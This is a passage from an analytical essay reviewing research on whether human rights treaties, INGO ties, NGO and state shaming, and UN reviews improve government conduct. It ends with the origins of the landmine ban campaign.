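| Type of country | No treaties, no memberships | Six treaties, no memberships | No treaties, many memberships | Six treaties, many memberships |
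|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 21% | 33% | 14% | 26% |
| Autocracy | 32% | 46% | 24% | 37% |

The last column fits poorly with the optimistic half of their argument. An autocracy with six treaties and many INGO memberships is more likely to practise widespread repression than one with neither (37% against 32%), so INGO ties reduce the association between treaties and repression but don't cancel it. The model also adds the two effects together, so it does not test whether INGOs achieve more in countries that have ratified treaties, which one would expect if treaties give them a tool.

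Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between governments that used a treaty as cover for abuse and governments that were already becoming more repressive when they ratified one. Their model therefore also does not show that ratification makes governments more repressive.

The treaty result also weakens once the model allows for changes over time. One version adds a marker for the years after the Cold War. Another gives each year its own baseline, which removes any change that affected all countries equally.

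| Version of the model | Six treaties | 1,000 INGO memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | −0.41 | +0.3 |
| With a marker for the years after the Cold War | −0.26 | +0.4 |
| With a baseline for each year | −0.20 | +0.5 |

In the last version, the treaty effect is no longer statistically significant, but the INGO effect still is. This version also leaves out the previous year's score, so the change can't be attributed to the yearly baselines alone. This omission changes the unit of the scale, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the treaty effect is already weaker in the second version, which keeps the previous score. The link between treaties and worse conduct therefore seems more sensitive to these changes than the link between INGOs and better conduct, which survives them.

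### Open countries and stricter monitors

A statistically stable result can still mislead about causes. Citizens can join international organisations more easily if their government does not jail people for contact with foreigners. When a government becomes less repressive, memberships and the human rights score may both rise, even if the INGOs had nothing to do with it. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui themselves describe repressive states as opening their borders and allowing citizens to join INGOs.

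The model gave essentially the same results when every explanatory factor was measured a year earlier. This check helps address the possibility that INGOs arrive in response to the same year's improvement. It does less to account for some countries having been more open than others for decades, because a country that is open this year was usually open last year too. Allowing for democracy and income removes part of this difference, but two countries with the same democracy rating can treat visiting activists very differently.

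The count also covers INGOs of every kind, so an international society of dentists presumably counts as much as Amnesty International. Perhaps all such ties help, because they give people friends abroad who will ask questions if those people disappear. But the coefficient doesn't measure the effect of campaigning, let alone of the public criticism that studies of shaming examine.

The treaty result faces a different objection, about the human rights scores. Suppose police in some country beat 1,000 prisoners in 1980 and 500 in 2000. If monitors heard about only a few of the beatings in 1980 and did not call them torture, but heard about most of them in 2000 and called them torture, the later report could look worse even though the abuse had halved. Because countries also ratified more treaties over those years, anyone who took the scores at face value would then find that treaties were associated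 with more abuse.

Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights*, argues that this is what happened. Using data that adjust for human rights reports becoming stricter over time, he finds that countries which ratify treaties respect human rights more, and that the result holds across several ways of measuring it. Like the opposite result, this is an association, and governments that plan to behave well may be more willing to ratify.

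Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had anticipated a related problem, that ratifying a treaty might attract closer reporting on a country. They picked 15 countries at random and counted the words about torture in the State Department's reports from three years before each country ratified the Convention Against Torture, the year it ratified, and three years after. They found no systematic increase in the word count.

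The figures look less reassuring than that. Of the 15 countries, 14 had ratified the convention. In 11 of those 14, the reports had more words about torture three years after ratification than three years before, and the average length rose from about 256 words to 551. Eight of the countries had the same human rights score at both dates, yet the later text was longer for all of them.

The figures fit Fariss's argument that monitors were recording more over time, whether or not ratification contributed. However, they cover only 14 countries, and longer reports are not necessarily harsher. The reports may also have grown just as much for countries that never ratified anything.

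Cingranelli and Filippov dispute Fariss's account. They question whether standards changed, and whether mass killings, which Fariss includes in his measure, belong on the same scale as other abuses. They find no improvement in human rights over time in their own models.

Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, tested where any bias might come from. Monitors write reports on each country, and academics then turn the reports into scores. The team trained computer programs on reports and scores from successive ten-year periods, and checked how well each program predicted the scores of recent reports. If the relationship between words and scores had stayed the same, a program trained on reports from the late 1970s and 1980s should have done about as well as one trained on newer reports. The team also ran an experiment on the scorers to see whether they had become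 stricter.

The researchers concluded that the scores are biased but found no sign that the scorers were responsible, so they think the bias probably enters when monitors gather information and write the reports. This supports Fariss's diagnosis more than his remedy, because the researchers also criticise earlier corrections for assuming how the bias worked without testing it. Finding that the scores are biased also doesn't establish how large the bias is.

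If Fariss's correction is broadly right, treaties and INGO ties are both associated with better conduct, and the sharp contrast between them disappears. The positive result for INGOs is probably less vulnerable to this correction than the negative result for treaties, because INGO memberships presumably also grew over the period, so stricter monitoring would have made INGOs look less helpful than they were.

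### The worst governments

*Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007) asks whether treaties simply need more time to work on very repressive governments. Time could matter because officials may have to learn new habits, and some states cannot comply at first even if they want to. The study covers the Convention Against Torture and the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 182 countries from 1976 to 2003, using Amnesty International's reports as its main source.

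Repressive governments were as likely to have joined these treaties as governments that protected their citizens fairly well. By 2003, the estimated chance that either kind had joined at least one was close to 100%. For most of the worst governments, joining made no clear difference even many years later.

Other researchers had been more hopeful. As Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui recount, Eric Neumayer found in 2005 that treaties often improve respect for human rights, mainly in democracies and in countries with strong civil society. Beth Simmons argued in 2006 that treaties matter most where people have experienced accountable government and refuse to let their leaders abandon it. But democracy and civil society did not explain what happened under the most abusive governments. This limits what either states or civil society groups can expect to achieve there, because a treaty that works by giving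 local people grounds for complaint will not work where the government kills those who complain.

The findings are about governments' compliance with treaties, so INGOs may still be useful in such countries. An INGO may help to free one prisoner without changing the country's overall human rights score. The study also relies on the same kind of scores as the earlier one, so the same doubts about changing standards apply.

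### The European Union and local NGOs

Ana Bracic's *Reaching the Individual* (2016) compares the effects of state commitments and civil society groups by observing how people behave. She used trust games with 606 people to study discrimination against Roma, a minority who face prejudice across much of Europe, in three towns. Two of the towns were in Slovenia, which joined the European Union in 2004, and one was in Croatia, which joined in 2013.

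In a trust game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to pass to another. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. Passing more money makes sense only if the first player expects the second to be fair. People who pass less to Roma than to others are discriminating, and because real money is at stake, tolerance is harder to fake in the game than in a survey.

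Bracic found that people discriminated against Roma in the Croatian town and one of the two Slovenian towns, but found little sign of discrimination in the other, where a local NGO had worked to improve relations between Roma and their neighbours. Both Slovenian towns were in the EU, so EU membership alone evidently does not explain the difference.

The 606 players, about 200 per town, are enough to measure behaviour in each town reasonably well. But the effect of NGOs has to be judged by comparing just three towns, only one of which had this kind of NGO work. Relations there may already have been better, which could also have made it easier for the NGO to operate. Settling this would require more towns, perhaps another thirty, rather than more players in each.

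Croatia is also an imperfect comparison for Slovenia, because it had opened EU membership talks in 2005 and was under pressure to meet European standards before it joined. The comparison therefore shows what membership adds to several years of preparing for it. A country that had never applied would have made a clearer contrast.

Judith Kelley's *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (2004) gives stronger evidence for state power. She examined policy towards ethnic minorities in Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia after the Cold War. European institutions sometimes relied on persuasion alone, through visits, advice and criticism from their officials, and sometimes also made membership conditional on better policies. Persuasion alone usually failed when domestic opposition was strong. Adding membership conditions often overcame that opposition, while persuasion helped shape the content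 of the new policies.

After independence, Latvia allowed its non-citizens, many of them Russian speakers, to apply for citizenship only in stages according to their age and place of birth. It abolished that timetable in 1998 under pressure from the EU and other European bodies. A government that ignores advice about a few hundred thousand Russian speakers may follow it when refusing would put its own voters' prospects of joining the EU at risk.

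Kelley compares two methods that governments and their joint institutions used, so her study doesn't compare states with NGOs. But most NGOs have only persuasion and publicity, and her results suggest that these will often be too weak against a determined majority. However, the results come from countries that badly wanted to join the EU. The offer of membership won't sway a government that doesn't want it, and the EU cannot make that offer to most of the world.

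Kelley and Bracic can both be right because Kelley studied laws and policies, while Bracic studied how ordinary people treated each other. A parliament can change a citizenship law to satisfy the EU, but that doesn't make people trust their neighbours. Much discrimination happens in shops, schools and job interviews, where a local group that brings people together may have more influence than a distant institution.

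### Treaties as tools for civil society

The Helsinki Final Act shows how others can use an empty promise. In 1975, the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly every European country signed this non-binding declaration. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept the borders drawn after the Second World War. In return, they agreed to language about human rights, apparently expecting little to come of it.

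In May 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents formed a group in Moscow to document how their government was breaking the Helsinki Final Act. Activist groups elsewhere in the Soviet bloc, including Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia, made similar use of the agreement. In 1978, supporters in the United States founded Helsinki Watch, which later grew into Human Rights Watch. Western governments could raise the activists' cases at the follow-up meetings that the agreement provided for.

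Daniel Thomas studied the Act's effects in socialist countries. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui single out his argument as close to their own: a government's commitment tends to be empty, but private groups can use it to bring about political change. In the short run, the activists suffered badly. The Soviet authorities sent Orlov to a labour camp, and arrests had forced the Moscow group to disband by 1982.

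The Final Act's contribution to the collapse of communist rule years later is hard to judge, since economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms also mattered, and Soviet dissidents had been active before 1975. The Act did at least give those dissidents a text that their own leaders had signed and then published at home, so officials could not dismiss it as foreign propaganda without some embarrassment.

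Simmons argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties work mainly through domestic politics. A treaty can put an issue before a parliament that would otherwise have ignored it, give lawyers something to cite in court, and give citizens more reason to organise because their demands now have official backing. Her argument implies that treaties should matter most in countries between secure dictatorship, where people can't use the new rights, and stable democracy, where they often have them already.

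Some case studies describe treaties working through domestic institutions. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite research suggesting that human rights treaties led Japan to reduce the legal barriers facing its Korean residents, and that the Convention Against Torture changed how Israel interrogates suspected terrorists. Both countries have courts and lawyers that can use a treaty, although researchers may also have chosen these cases because a change was already visible.

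If Simmons is right, a model like Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's will misjudge how much treaties and civil society groups each contribute. Suppose a country ratifies the Convention Against Torture and its government does nothing. Ten years later, a local group uses the convention to win a court case, and police stop beating suspects. For the first decade, the treaty appears to have no effect. When conduct finally improves, the model may attribute the change to the group's ties abroad, even though the group would have lost the case without the treaty. A better test would be whether the same group achieves more after its government ratifies than before, and whether treaties have more effect in countries where such groups can work.

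### Private groups inside state institutions, and states behind private groups

Civil society groups also influence the state itself. Dongwook Kim (2013) studied the spread of national human rights institutions, which are public bodies, such as commissions and ombudsmen, that promote human rights and often investigate complaints. He found that human rights INGOs helped to spread these institutions, and that countries with stronger ties to such groups were more likely to create one. Only a government could set one up, since this usually takes a law and public money.

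But creating a commission is a formal step, and governments can stop it from changing practice as easily as they can a treaty, by appointing loyal members, underfunding it or ignoring its reports. Countries that welcome INGOs may also have been more likely to create a commission anyway, a problem that also affects the membership counts. Still, a commission gives campaigners a permanent local office that can receive complaints, which a distant UN committee does not.

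Governments also use private groups to reach people they cannot easily influence themselves. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call this orchestration. A government or an international organisation gives money, information or public approval to private bodies that share its goals, so that they can influence a third party. The private bodies take part voluntarily. For example, the UN Environment Programme helped to establish the Global Reporting Initiative, a private organisation that writes standards for companies' reports on their environmental and social effects.

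Orchestration appeals to international organisations because they often lack the authority or staff to deal with companies directly. The private partner gains resources and standing that it would struggle to get alone. The organisation accepts limited control, because its partner joined voluntarily and can leave or pursue its own priorities.

Support from a foreign government also makes a civil society group more vulnerable. A group that appears to be an instrument of that government may lose the trust that made it useful, and a repressive government may use the foreign money as a pretext to close it. The group can also lose its income for political reasons, as happened in 2025 to groups that depended on American support.

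## Does it matter who makes the criticism?

Who makes the criticism probably does matter. Governments are more likely to agree to a request from a friend than to a similar one from a rival. NGO criticism alone has no clear effect on torture and killing, but it seems to help when other governments take it up. The evidence is much better on what governments concede in public than on how their police behave afterwards. In one experiment, though, people reacted in much the same way to foreign and local critics.

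Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui counted INGO memberships, not criticism. Studies of shaming count public criticisms and look at what happened next.

### How shaming might work

Suppose Amnesty International reports that the police in some country torture detainees. The police already know this, and the government usually does too, so the report can change things only through its effect on other people.

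Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz (2012) argue in *Makers and Shapers* that when abuse worsens, citizens have to hear about it before fewer of them believe that their government respects human rights. In repressive countries, they often hear about it from NGOs. They can then protest, vote against the government or take it to court.

Abroad, the report may damage the government's reputation. A government that breaks its word on torture looks like a less reliable partner in a trade agreement. Other states may also punish it directly, and some evidence suggests that NGOs provoke this. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* reports that repressive governments are more likely to face sanctions when human rights groups are active against them. Murdie and Peksen (2014), in *The impact of human rights ingo shaming on humanitarian interventions*, found that NGO criticism made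 military intervention more likely in non-Western countries between 1990 and 2005. Buyers may react too. Peterson, Murdie and Asal (2018), in *Human Rights NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States*, used trade data for 1990 to 2008 and found that abuse publicised by NGOs reduced a country's exports, but only to countries that treated their own people better.

These three results show how outsiders reacted, not whether the abuse declined. Foreign ministries may also be reacting to the same massacre as the NGOs, rather than to the NGOs' criticism. Statisticians can adjust for a country's yearly human rights score, but a minister deciding on sanctions has usually seen a good deal of news that the score leaves out.

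### Criticism by NGOs

Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, compared criticism of 145 countries by NGOs, the news media and the UN from 1975 to 2000. For each country and year, she counted Amnesty's press releases and background reports, and articles about human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*. For the UN, she recorded whether its Commission on Human Rights had passed a resolution condemning the country. She looked at two outcomes a year later. One was political terror, meaning killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, on a scale from 0 (none) to 8 (widespread). The other was abuse of political rights, such as rigged elections, on a scale from 0 to 6.

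Only Amnesty's criticism had a statistically significant link with later terror, and more criticism went with more terror. The model is roughly:

$$T_{it} = 0.414\,T_{i,t-1} + 0.170\,T_{i,t-2} + 0.188\,T_{i,t-3} + 0.015\,A_{i,t-1} + \text{other factors} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $T_{it}$ is the terror score of country $i$ in year $t$, and $A_{i,t-1}$ is the logarithm of the amount Amnesty published about that country the year before. The other factors include democracy, income, population, war and treaty membership.

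The increase in terror is small. Going from no Amnesty publicity to the most in the data raises $A$ by about 6.6, which adds 6.6 × 0.015, or 0.1 points, to the terror score a year later. If the publicity continued indefinitely, the increase would grow, because each year's terror carries over into the next three, but it would level off at 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.772), or about 0.4 points on an eight-point scale. These figures are better evidence that Amnesty's criticism did not reduce terror than that it caused more.

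When Hafner-Burton combined the three critics into one index and looked at each abuse separately, criticism was followed by more torture and disappearances, but in some versions of the model by fewer abuses of political rights. She found no clear fall in terror even ten years later, and democracies responded no better than other governments.

She offers two explanations for the difference between terror and political rights. A government can pass an election law more easily than it can control every prison guard. Or it may hold the election its critics demanded and then use violence against the opposition so that it loses. In Zimbabwe in 2008, supporters of President Robert Mugabe attacked his rival Morgan Tsvangirai and Tsvangirai's followers until he withdrew from the race.

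It is hard to tell from these data whether criticism ever makes a government more violent. Amnesty may focus on countries where repression is getting worse, although it clearly has other reasons for choosing targets. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible terror score, but only three of them were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which also included the United Kingdom and the United States. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for how Amnesty chooses targets by using factors that predict criticism but should not affect repression, such as how often a country misses votes at the UN. The results were similar, but these predictors were weak in the model of terror, and she advises particular caution about that model. As with treaties, closer monitoring could also worsen a country's score even if its police behave no differently.

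Murdie and Davis, in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012), asked whether NGO criticism works better when others also criticise. They used a database of Reuters news reports covering more than 400 human rights organisations. It records who did what to whom on which day, for instance that Human Rights Watch made a demand of the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. According to their OpenGlobalRights summary, *Shaming and blaming*, the data yielded about 1,300 yearly observations of some 130 countries between 1992 and 2004.

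Governments treated their citizens better after NGO criticism only when the country also had many human rights groups of its own, or when foreign governments, international organisations or prominent individuals joined in the criticism. Treatment improved most when both conditions were met. Outside pressure mattered more than local groups, and it seemed to work even in countries that had none.

The importance of outside pressure fits the idea that NGOs succeed mainly by recruiting governments. But foreign governments may also prefer to join campaigns that are already winning. If a shaky regime looks ready to release its prisoners, a foreign minister can demand their release at little risk and share the credit. Counting Reuters reports has a similar problem, since agency journalists probably cover criticism that people already take seriously.

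### Friends and rivals

If foreign governments make NGO criticism effective, it should matter which governments they are. Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that a government's friends and allies are its most effective critics and also the most reluctant, because both the critic and the target have something to lose.

Criticism from a friendly state is more believable than criticism from a rival, and riskier to ignore. Suppose France and Iran both accuse Morocco of mistreating prisoners. Moroccan officials can dismiss Iran's accusation as an attempt to make their country look bad. They can't easily say this of France, which gains nothing by annoying a partner and so presumably means what it says. If they ignore France, they may also lose some of its investment or diplomatic support.

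But France also stands to lose. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the United States was slow to criticise Saudi Arabia, which threatened economic retaliation. A government that criticises a rival has no partnership to protect and may win applause at home. In a Public Seminar essay, Terman recalls that Senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting a Snowden Street for the American embassy in Beijing. In the UChicago News interview *When does shaming work*, Terman concludes that governments use shaming most often where it is least likely to help.

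The best evidence for her argument comes from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on each other's human rights records. The government under review receives about 150 recommendations on average and has to say which it accepts, so researchers can compare how it responds to similar recommendations from different countries. Political scientists analysed all 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, sorting them by subject and by how much they demanded. Governments accepted 96% of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for almost nothing, and 56% of those that asked for a specific change in behaviour.

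The researchers measured friendship partly by how similarly two countries vote at the UN. Friends made milder recommendations, but when recommendations were equally demanding and on the same subject, the government under review was more likely to accept them from a friend. An increase of one standard deviation in voting similarity raised the chance of acceptance by 6 percentage points, or 8 for the most demanding recommendations. Governments were also more likely to accept recommendations from countries that sold them weapons. Formal alliances made a difference only when the researchers left UN voting out of the model, and the results for aid donors were inconsistent.

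These categories do not capture every difference between recommendations. There are only eight subjects and three levels of severity, so "investigate the death of this journalist" and "reform the criminal code" might count as equivalent. A friendly diplomat may have asked beforehand which demand the other government would accept. If so, friendly governments get more acceptances because they make easier demands, rather than because the relationship makes them more persuasive.

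Governments also don't always carry out the recommendations they accept. UPR Info, an NGO that follows the reviews, judged that within two and a half years governments had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they accepted, compared with 19% of the others. Acceptance itself may not explain this large difference, since governments presumably accept the things they were planning to do anyway.

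Terman's case studies raise similar questions. Aloisi (2024), in a review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, recounts her argument that American criticism after the Khashoggi killing led Saudi Arabia to free some dissidents, and that more pressure would have brought more reform. Nobody can check the second claim, because the Biden administration instead accepted that the Saudi crown prince had legal immunity. In a contrasting case, an Iranian court sentenced a woman, Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, to death by stoning for adultery. Western governments loudly condemned the sentence, and Iran responded by alleging propaganda and pointing out that the United States also has the death penalty. Yet Iran never carried out the stoning, and it released her in 2014. Iran may have yielded to the criticism while publicly defying it, in which case criticism from rivals achieved more than it seemed to.

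The topic of the criticism matters as well. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) describes how governments are harsher on their friends over some violations than others, depending on how sensitive the issue is for the target. In a talk on related work, Terman said that rivals tend to pick the issues that most threaten a regime's legitimacy. A government's friends may therefore press it on schooling for girls but stay silent about its political prisoners, leaving only its rivals to speak for the people in most danger.

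### What NGOs can do without an alliance

An NGO has no arms contract or military base to lose, so it can criticise Saudi Arabia as freely as Iran. Amnesty has also criticised the British and American governments, which gives it some claim to be even-handed. But the Saudi government loses little by ignoring an NGO. By Terman's reasoning, an NGO's criticism is often more believable than a rival state's but less threatening than a friendly state's.

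That suggests NGOs should aim many of their campaigns at the friends of abusive governments. An American group that wants prisoners released in Egypt might achieve more by lobbying Congress about military aid than by writing to the Egyptian government. The Universal Periodic Review makes this easier. NGOs submit reports before each review, and many travel to Geneva to persuade diplomats to raise particular cases. UPR Info's meetings brought representatives of more than 1,500 NGOs and national human rights institutions together with diplomats from 163 missions.

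This strategy depends on governments that will listen. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, quotes Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, as saying that persuading Western governments to press others over abuses is "increasingly ineffective". If Neier is right, NGOs have lost part of what made their criticism work. Even without a powerful government's support, they can still inform citizens of the country they criticize, collect evidence for later trials and help individual prisoners.

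### Experiments that change the speaker

The clearest way to test whether the source matters is to give people the same message from different sources. Sarah Bush and Amaney Jamal did something close to this in a nationally representative survey in Jordan, reported in *Anti-Americanism, Authoritarian Politics, and Attitudes about Women's Representation* (2015). They told some people that the United States supported women in politics and others that Jordanian imams did.

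Although the United States is unpopular in Jordan, an American endorsement had no effect, on average, on support for women's representation. Whether people supported or opposed Jordan's rulers mattered more. Both the American and the local endorsement lowered support for women's representation significantly more among the rulers' opponents than among their supporters, perhaps because people who distrust their government also distrust reforms that it and its allies favour, whoever recommends them.

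The message in Jordan was an endorsement, which is gentler than criticism. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested how Americans respond to foreign criticism over the Paris Agreement on climate change. Americans who read that other countries had criticised the United States for failing to meet its commitments became more supportive of meeting them. Terman found the opposite tendency in her research on human rights. She says criticism from abroad makes people more nationalistic and more hostile to human rights campaigners.

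These results need not conflict. Missing an emissions target is a specific failure that a country can correct, and citizens can admit it without thinking badly of themselves, whereas an accusation that a country mistreats women or minorities can sound like a judgement on its whole culture. The experiments took place in different countries and used different wording, so nobody can say how much of the contrast comes from the subject of the criticism and how much from the audience or the wording. All of them measured opinion within minutes of the message, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or changes what a government does.

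### When the UN is the critic

A UN condemnation needs the support of a majority of the member governments of the UN's human rights body, so citizens may read it as a sign that much of the world agrees with them. One study tested whether this encourages women to protest, using Reuters reports from 142 countries between 1991 and 2009. Its model predicts about 6 protests by women a year in a typical country, and 13.7 after a public UN resolution against the government. Criticism by women's NGOs was associated with a smaller increase, of about 4.8.

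The comparison favours the UN, but the same model predicts 4.9 violent protests by women and 1.2 peaceful ones in a typical year without a UN resolution, and it is hard to believe that about four in five protests by women are violent. Reuters probably reports riots much more readily than sit-ins, and a UN resolution may bring more reporters to the country. UN resolutions also tend to follow crises that would cause protests anyway. The researchers tried to adjust for this problem and got similar results, but they can't rule it out with their data.

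Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, has a better answer to the problem that critics choose their targets, because he uses the lottery that set the order of the UN's reviews. The main exceptions to the lottery were 56 current or incoming members of the Human Rights Council, whose dates depended on when their terms ended. Schmidt compared countries under review with countries that were not, from 2008 to 2020:

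| Government action | Years without a review | Years with a review |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty for opposition figures | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Starting to try officials for abuses, after a year with no trials | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Creating a truth commission | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The percentages imply roughly 480 reviews. On that basis, the reviews led to 10 extra amnesties and 22 extra trial starts, and there were about 6 fewer truth commissions than expected. The results for trials and truth commissions became less certain in a stricter test that kept the dates of the 56 members fixed.

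Schmidt thinks governments choose steps that look good and carry little risk. If so, leaders who can act quickly and alone should respond most. The changes in amnesties and truth commissions were indeed greatest where courts had little power over the executive.

In his most direct example, Israel announced during its review in October 2013 that it would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Several governments praised the decision and asked for more releases. But Israel had already agreed, with American help, to release prisoners as a step towards peace with the Palestinians, so the review may have influenced the timing more than the decision. If anything, the case suggests that pressure from a close ally works.

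Reviews did not change how much governments tortured or killed. They also had no effect on popular participation in politics, which weakens Hafner-Burton's tentative finding that criticism improves political rights. Schmidt explains the lack of change in torture much as Hafner-Burton does: police and soldiers hide abuse from their superiors, or commit it because they were poorly trained, and a few hours of questions in Geneva won't fix either problem.

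In the review, NGOs and UN experts write reports and diplomats ask the questions. The lottery shows their combined effect, but not whose contribution persuaded anyone.

### Grades from Washington

The best case for criticism by a single government comes from the American campaign against human trafficking. Every year since 2001, the State Department has graded governments on their efforts to stop trafficking. It puts those that do enough in Tier 1 and the worst in Tier 3, and since 2004 it has used a watch list to warn those at risk of being downgraded. A Tier 3 government can lose some American aid, although the president may waive the penalty.

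*Politics by Number* (2015), by Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the American report included them, and also when the State Department put them on the watch list. Kelley's *Scorecard Diplomacy* (2017) argues that governments care about the grades largely because they care about their reputation. She points out that grades have some advantages over ordinary criticism. They come back every year, they let a minister see that a neighbour has done better, and they can go up, so a government that passes a law can hope for praise within months.

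This is a stronger result than most on shaming because it concerns a specific law and not just a promise. But it may have other causes. In 2000 the UN adopted a treaty against trafficking that also required members to make it a crime, and many countries joined in the same years. Comparing countries on the watch list with others helps, since the treaty applied to both, but the State Department may have put pressure on governments where it thought pressure would work. The threat to aid also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from the grade alone. And a law against trafficking is formal adoption, which doesn't show that fewer people were trafficked.

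Snyder is more sceptical about grades in general. In his discussion of a later volume edited by Kelley and Simmons, he accepts that bad grades annoy officials but finds less evidence that the ranking itself creates strong social pressure. In his reading, conduct improves after a ranking mainly in democracies where people already sympathise with the norm and the state has the means to comply.

NGOs grade governments too. Freedom House grades them on civil liberties and Transparency International on corruption, and some groups now grade AI companies. An NGO can copy the annual schedule, the comparison with neighbours and the chance of a better grade, but not the threat to cut aid or the American ambassador's visit to the interior minister before the grades come out. The trafficking results are therefore evidence for grades backed by a powerful state.

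### Backlash

Snyder thinks shaming often strengthens the conduct it condemns. He draws on the psychological distinction between guilt, which concerns something a person did and can put right, and shame, which implies that something is wrong with the person. People take pride in the groups they belong to, so when outsiders denounce a practice that many in the group support, members feel that the contempt is aimed at them. Religious leaders and politicians can then present the practice as a tradition under attack and recruit followers to defend it. If those followers build parties and organisations, the resistance may outlast the original dispute.

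By this account, shaming goes wrong least often when:

- the critic belongs to the group
- the criticism is about a particular act that people can stop
- the criticism leaves popular attitudes alone
- it also puts pressure on those who help the offender

These conditions are hard for a human rights group to meet. Snyder looked at the ten most recent Human Rights Watch reports in March 2019. All ten covered abuses based partly on widespread attitudes, such as prejudice against disabled children in Kazakhstan. By his count, between six and eight went beyond criticising the government to shaming it. The sample is very small, and he judged the tone himself. He also notes that the writers took care to quote local people for the harshest criticism where they could, and to avoid opening with international law.

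Ugandan President Yoweri Museveni is one of the clearest examples of a leader benefiting from foreign criticism. His government called the campaign against its anti-homosexuality bill a new form of colonialism, and he signed the bill at a very public ceremony in 2014. Aloisi's review also recounts the case of Amina Lawal, a Nigerian woman whom an Islamic court sentenced to death by stoning for adultery in 2002. The international campaign to save her spread false information about the case and stereotypes about Muslims. Nigerian activists then faced retaliation and accusations of slandering their own country, and they asked the foreign campaigners to stop. A Nigerian appeal court overturned the sentence in 2003.

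These cases show that backlash happens, but not that it is usual. Schmidt found no sign of it on any of his measures across the UN's reviews, and he cites survey experiments by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock in which people did not become more committed to their views when they met arguments against them. The reviews may escape backlash because every country has to undergo one and diplomats are mostly polite to each other. Backlash seems more likely when a campaign singles out one country in the middle of an election or is led by a former colonial power.

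Governments may also take revenge on those who supply the criticism. After its own UN review, Equatorial Guinea arrested local LGBT activists. Schmidt treats this as a response to the review, although the link appears only as a question in the title of the American diplomatic report he relies on. Such cases are hard to count because the most effective threats keep activists from going to Geneva at all and so leave no trace.

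A quieter method is to make the critics' work illegal or unaffordable. More than 130 countries repress NGOs, according to the study of women's protests. Governments increasingly use burdensome registration rules, bans on political activity and limits on foreign money, because these attract less attention than beating up activists, which damages a country's reputation. A 2009 Ethiopian law barred groups from working on human rights if they got more than a tenth of their money from abroad. Few Ethiopian groups could raise the rest at home, and the law stayed in force for ten years. India has withdrawn the licences of thousands of NGOs under its law on foreign contributions, and it cut off foreign grants to the Lawyers Collective, a legal group that had represented critics of the government. As Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán defended similar restrictions by calling such groups paid activists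 for foreign interests.

Restrictions of this kind seem to work, since UN condemnation was followed by a smaller increase in women's protests where governments had cracked down on NGOs. If Murdie and Davis are right, foreign governments can still exert pressure from outside after the local groups have gone, but they will know less about what to ask for. Local activists also face greater risks than foreign officials. A foreign minister who misjudges a speech loses a trade deal at worst, while the lawyer who sent him the evidence may lose her licence or her freedom. He therefore has good reason to ask her before making the speech.

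## What did campaigns on landmines and autonomous weapons achieve?

The campaign against landmines got about four-fifths of the world's governments to give up a weapon that many of their armies already owned. The campaign against autonomous weapons, launched in 2013, has so far got governments to agree to two more years of work on rules that may not be binding. The two campaigns used similar methods and shared some leading organisations. The biggest difference is probably that most armies could manage without antipersonnel mines, while the strongest armies expect to need autonomy in their weapons.

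### From field hospitals to a treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a soldier or a child steps on it or touches it, and can do so decades after a war ends. Governments had restricted mines since 1980 through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. But its original rules on mines were weak and didn't cover civil wars.

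Aid workers were the first to see the injuries landmines caused. Surgeons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treated mine victims in Cambodia and Afghanistan, often farmers and children. In 1991, Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights documented the injuries in Cambodia and called for a ban. Six groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They included a mine-clearance charity, a group that fitted artificial legs and an organisation of American veterans of the Vietnam War, so opponents couldn't easily claim that the campaigners knew nothing about mines.

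The landmine campaign sought a total ban, although it could have asked for safer mines, such as ones that switch themselves off. A ban is easier to check because an army either has mines or doesn't, whereas outsiders can rarely tell whether it has laid them carefully. Price reports that new norms are more likely to succeed when campaigners can graft them onto accepted ones. Campaigners against mines could use the old rule that soldiers must distinguish between fighters and civilians, which a mine cannot do.

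Campaigners also challenged the military case for mines. A study commissioned by the ICRC and published in 1996 concluded that antipersonnel mines had rarely made much difference in past wars. That year, 15 retired American officers publicly urged President Clinton to support a ban. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

Governments first tried to deal with mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which takes decisions by consensus. A review conference that began in 1995 ended in May 1996 with tighter rules, including a requirement that mines be detectable, but no ban. In October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa to discuss what to do next. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many of the diplomats present by ending the meeting with an invitation to return and sign a treaty by December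 1997.

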